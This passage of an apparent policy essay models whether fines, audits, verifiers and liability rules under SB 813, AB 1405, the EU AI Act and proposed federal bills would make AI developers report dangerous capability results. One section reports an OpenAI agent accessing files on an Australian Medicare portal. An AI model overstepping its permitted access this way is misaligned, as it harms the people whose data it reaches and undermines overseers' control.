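Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The version that Weil criticised for shielding certified developers from lawsuits did not become law. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, the private verifiers discussed earlier. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

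A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out an open bribe, but it would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where auditors wanted the plants to hire them again. A state that wants reliable verifiers could still add random assignment or repeat checks when it writes the criteria.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling the kind of audits it covers must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can remove auditors who break its rules and refer them to the attorney general. Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditing firms may not retaliate against staff who report it. This creates another way to uncover hidden results, since an auditor's employee might know that the firm had softened a report.

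The legislature weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous twelve months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, and adds a general rule against conflicts of interest. An auditor who hopes to work for an AI company can therefore be lenient during the audit and apply for a job there once it ends.

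### The European Union

The EU AI Act has the largest fines. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the Act's rules on these models, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when asked, or for refusing access for an evaluation. The last two grounds come close to a penalty for concealment. Fryer's *The Economics of Regulating AI* gives the Act's maximum fine as 7 percent, which applies to banned uses of AI.

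The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This lets the EU set both p and q, though the Act does not say how often the Office must use these powers. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) also promise to send the Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most capable models, and in most cases to have outside evaluators test the model. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

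Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. This rewards a promise to report, whether or not the company keeps it in a particular case. By contrast, Article 99, which covers most other violations, includes among its factors for fines whether the company itself reported the violation to the authorities. A developer that hid a crossing and wanted to confess would have no comparable assurance under Article 101. The Commission could still be lenient, because it must consider proportionality, but the developer would have to confess before knowing how lenient.

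### Promises and bills

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so breaking it carries no fine. How much it encourages honest reporting depends on what the auditors are allowed to see, who receives their findings, and whether customers and investors would punish a company that broke the accord.

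Congress is considering a stronger measure, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act as an offshoot of a broader AI package. On 17 September the bill's co-sponsor Jay Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

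amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary critical of the bill, describes how its duties rise with a company's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses the model internally.

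Having verifiers judge whether a developer's thresholds are adequate would close a gap in the state laws, which let developers write their own thresholds and so pass a compliance audit by setting weak ones. However, the bill leaves developers to hire their own verifiers, which raises the familiar objection about conflicts of interest. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that supports private verification, relies on the government's power to revoke licences, but it also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

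The commentary warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could delay launches and favour the largest companies. A queue that every very large developer must join does not change K, because a developer cannot avoid it by hiding a result. If only developers that reported a crossing had to wait, the queue would add to K and make hiding more attractive.

### The largest burden each fine can support

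Solving the truthful-reporting condition for K gives the largest reporting burden that a penalty for concealment can support:

K ≤ pqF / (1 − pq).

When pq is 0.2, this is F/4. The table applies it to the caps, assuming that the regulator imposes the maximum fine and that the developer loses nothing else for hiding the result. The EU row assumes a developer with $20 billion in turnover, whose maximum fine would be $600 million. All figures are in millions of dollars.

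| Largest fine (F) | pq = 0.05 | pq = 0.1 | pq = 0.2 | pq = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 3 (later violations in New York and Illinois) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 30 (New York's original cap for later violations) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 600 (EU, at the assumed turnover) | 32 | 67 | 150 | 400 |

In the running example, K is 100. With a fine of 1, the developer would lose 101 if caught misreporting, so the chance of catching it would have to be 99 percent for honest reporting to be its better option. With a fine of 600, it would lose 700, and a chance of about 14 percent would be enough. If q is 0.4, the EU could reach that chance by checking 36 percent of reports.

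Legislators cut the American penalty caps before the laws took their final form. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the cap in SB 53 was reduced from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its caps from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The cuts weakened the incentive to report honestly, but they made little difference for a burden of 100 because the original caps were also far too low.

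The caps apply to each violation, and hiding one crossing can lead to several violations. Suppose a developer hides a crossing for a year, publishes a false report at release, breaks its own framework, and leaves the crossing out of four quarterly summaries. If a court counted six violations, the maximum penalty would be 6 in California and 16 in New York (one fine of 1 and five of 3), which would support burdens of 1.5 and 4. To reach the penalty of 400 that the running example requires, the attorney general would need 400 violations in California or 134 in New York.

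Nobody has measured p or q for any of these regimes. In California and New York, p could be close to zero. In Illinois it will be 1, but the audit's power is unknown. In the EU it depends on how the AI Office uses its powers. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion for the American caps, since even a pq of 0.4 supports a burden of only 2, but it leaves the EU result undecided because the range from 32 to 400 includes the burden of 100.

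The EU's cap also grows with the company, and the burden probably does too. At a pq of 0.2, a fine of 3 percent of annual turnover makes honest reporting pay only if the burden is no more than 0.75 percent of turnover, which is less than three days of revenue. Delaying one model does not stop all sales, so the delay itself could last longer than that. If it cost a developer 5 percent of its revenue while it lasted, the fine would make reporting pay for delays of up to about 55 days. A developer that expected a six-month delay would still do better to hide the result, unless it feared other losses.

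### Losses outside the statutes

A developer that is caught may lose far more than the fine. The Commission can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Lost customers and lawsuits by investors also count towards F, but only if the concealment caused them. Customers who would leave on learning that a model was dangerous would also leave after an honest report.

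Suppose that exposure would cost a developer 60 in cancelled contracts, with a one-in-four chance of also paying investors 400 and a one-in-five chance of losing European sales worth 200. On average these losses come to 200. With a Californian fine of 1 added and a pq of 0.2, they are enough to make a developer report honestly if its burden is below about 50. The fine adds only 0.25 to that threshold. A developer with a burden of 100 would still hide.

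The EU's maximum fine would easily close this gap, but the maximum is a poor guide to the fine a company should expect. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, or 60, the total would be 260 and support a burden of 65. To support a burden of 100, the fine would have to be 200, a third of the maximum. AI developers cannot yet estimate the real figure from past cases, because there is no record of large fines against them, and a developer that expects lenient enforcement will behave as though the maximum were low.

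The American laws can therefore work mainly by making exposure more likely, while the punishment comes from other losses. Suppose there are no audits and a developer loses 200 in total if exposed. If protecting whistleblowers doubled the chance that an employee revealed a hidden result, from 5 to 10 percent, the largest burden the developer would accept rather than hide the result would rise from about 11 to 22. A rule against misleading the public can also increase the other losses, because a finding by the attorney general would give investors and customers evidence they could not have gathered alone.

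The size of the fine determines whether leniency would be useful. In California, staying silent costs a developer about 20 on average if the fine is its only extra loss, while confessing costs 100 even if the state forgives the fine, so no amnesty could make confession worthwhile. Under the EU's maximum fine, staying silent costs 140, so a developer that had already waited would come forward if its sanction for lateness were at most 40, or 7 percent of the maximum. Without a published policy, the developer has to guess whether the Commission would set the sanction that low. The EU, which has the strongest penalty, would therefore gain most from a clear rule on late disclosure.

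### Late disclosure of the Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. The report was about an incident rather than a test result placing a model above a capability threshold.

Depending on the dates within each month, one to three months passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 days passed before it told the government. A deadline that begins with discovery does not shorten the first period. It may even reward a developer for monitoring its agents less closely, because a developer that monitors closely learns earlier and must report earlier. As with capability tests, a deadline needs to be paired with a duty to look, such as a minimum level of monitoring.

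Probably none of the American laws required a report. Under SB 53, access to files is a critical safety incident only if it causes one of the listed harms or the model deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit if one had applied. Companies often excuse a slow report by saying they are still investigating, but that excuse would be weak under the California and New York laws, because both let a developer file a short report first and amend it later.

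The EU's reporting duty is also uncertain. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Whether the Medicare access counts depends on the definition of a serious incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI has not said whether it told the Office about the Australian breach, and it did not report a separate incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. It recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

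Even under a clear definition, penalties and rewards would work differently for incidents and capabilities. The operator of a breached portal has its own logs and may discover the access on its own. The developer is therefore in a position like the Danish taxpayer's, since another party may already hold the evidence. An internal test result has no such second record. The Medicare report is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI would treat a hidden capability, and the delay before that report doesn't show that OpenAI would conceal one.

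### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would check that developers met a heightened standard of care. In return, developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of their models. Several private bodies could compete, and a developer that disliked them all could stay under the ordinary law.

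The protection has two opposing effects on reporting. Fear of lawsuits gives a developer a reason to install safeguards even if it hides a capability. Suppose a developer that launches without safeguards expects misuse claims of 60, while one that reports and adds them expects 10. Hiding then saves 100 in safeguards and delay but adds 50 in claims, so the net burden of reporting is 50, and a penalty of 200 is enough to make the developer report when pq is 0.2. If the protection removes the claims in both cases, the burden rises to 100 and the penalty must be 400.

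Revoking the certificate of a developer that lied would make up some of the difference. But a developer that has installed safeguards expects claims of only 10 per model, so it would have to lose protection for 20 models to lose 200. A simpler remedy is to exclude from the protection any harm caused by a capability that the developer concealed. The developer would then face the 50 in claims again, provided that victims could prove the concealment and trace the harm to the model.

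But the protection also makes test records less risky to keep, which eases the problem that Ramakrishnan sees with lawsuits. If 20 of the burden of 100 came from the risk that a report would become evidence in a misuse case, the protection would cut the burden to 80 and the necessary penalty to 320. In this example, that reduction does not outweigh the lost fear of lawsuits, but nobody has the numbers to tell whether it would in practice.

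Ball could reply that certification also changes q. He wants to regulate whole companies rather than single models, so oversight could cover internal models, research practices and safety procedures. A verifier with that much access might have the detection power of 0.6 assumed earlier for an auditor who can read internal records and retrain the model. If it checked every certified developer, a penalty of 67, well below what the ordinary law would need, would be enough for a burden of 100.

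The result then depends on whether the verifier reports what it finds. At the 35 percent rate of Gujarat's old system, q would fall from 0.6 to 0.21 and the necessary penalty would rise to about 376. At the 86 percent rate of the reformed system, the penalty would be about 94. Ball says that his design includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among verifiers, and he sees competition with the ordinary law as an advantage. But the protection would appeal most to developers who would face many lawsuits under the ordinary law, and those are the developers whose customers could do the most traceable harm. A company that publishes its model's weights would gain little by joining, because misuse of the model is hard to trace.

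Legislators have so far adopted weaker versions of a full liability shield. SB 813 lets an audit count as evidence, and a pilot scheme in Connecticut gives certified companies some help in court, according to Weil. These versions preserve more of the deterrent effect of lawsuits than a full shield would, but they also give developers less reason to accept verification.

### A choice of two tracks

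Fryer, an economist at Harvard, starts from the problem that models of costly verification address, which is that a company knows things its regulator cannot see. He warns that heavy rules can backfire. He writes that companies he works with abandoned hiring algorithms that produced more meritocratic results than human judgement, because the legal risk was not worth it. This evidence comes from his own clients and is not a measured effect, but it illustrates the harm done by penalties that frighten companies with nothing to hide. He proposes letting companies choose between two tracks, with lighter treatment in exchange for openness.

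The theory of self-reporting can be used to test a simple menu of this kind. On the open track, a developer gives inspectors full access to its models and records, reports crossings and faces modest penalties. If inspectors catch concealment 60 percent of the time, a penalty of 67 is enough to make the developer report honestly. Openness costs every developer 15 in staff time and risk to trade secrets. On the closed track, a developer need not report but must pay for any harm it causes. For a dangerous model without safeguards, a 1 percent chance of causing 5,000 of harm makes the expected liability 50.

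With no further charge for using the closed track, nobody chooses the open track. The open track would cost a developer with a dangerous model 115 and one with a harmless model 15, while the closed track would cost them 50 and nothing. If the regulator charges 30 for using the closed track, the developer with the harmless model moves to the open track, and the one with the dangerous model stays on the closed track at a total cost of 80. The regulator can then infer which developer has the dangerous model, just as buyers could infer quality from the silence of Grossman's seller. If the charge is 65 or more, both choose the open track, and the developer with the dangerous model reports its crossing.

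This works partly because the regulator does not have to know which developer is dangerous. It still needs a rough idea of K to set the charge, but setting it too high does little harm in the example because nobody ends up paying it. That is an advantage over a fine for concealment, which can fall on honest developers after a mistaken audit.

The menu is less informative when harmless developers also have secrets. If opening its records would cost a harmless developer 80, it would stay on the closed track at a charge of 30, alongside the dangerous ones, and the regulator could infer little from the choice. At a charge of 65, the dangerous developer would move to the open track, but the harmless one would pay the charge to keep its secrets. Confidential inspections by staff who are barred from working for rivals would reduce the cost of opening records, as would letting inspectors test the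 model on the developer's own premises.

The closed track also assumes that the developer expects to pay for the harm. A developer that could lose at most 300 would face an expected liability of 3 instead of 50, and the charge needed to move it off the closed track would rise from 65 to 112. Optimism has a similar effect. A developer that believed the chance of a catastrophe to be 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent would expect to pay 5, and a charge of 65 would leave it on the closed track. The menu would then sort developers partly by how worried they were, with the least worried choosing the closed track and facing fewer questions.

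In a related result, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes set to match expected harm do not produce the best outcome for society when developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. They propose a two-stage decision, which achieves the best outcome in their model. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a controlled setting, then uses any trial results to decide whether to allow public release.

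A trial of this kind would produce new evidence about the model, so the regulator would rely less on the developer's own report. But the tests would have to be thorough. If the regulator used the developer's first report to decide which models needed a trial, a developer with something to hide would still have the same reason to describe its model as harmless.
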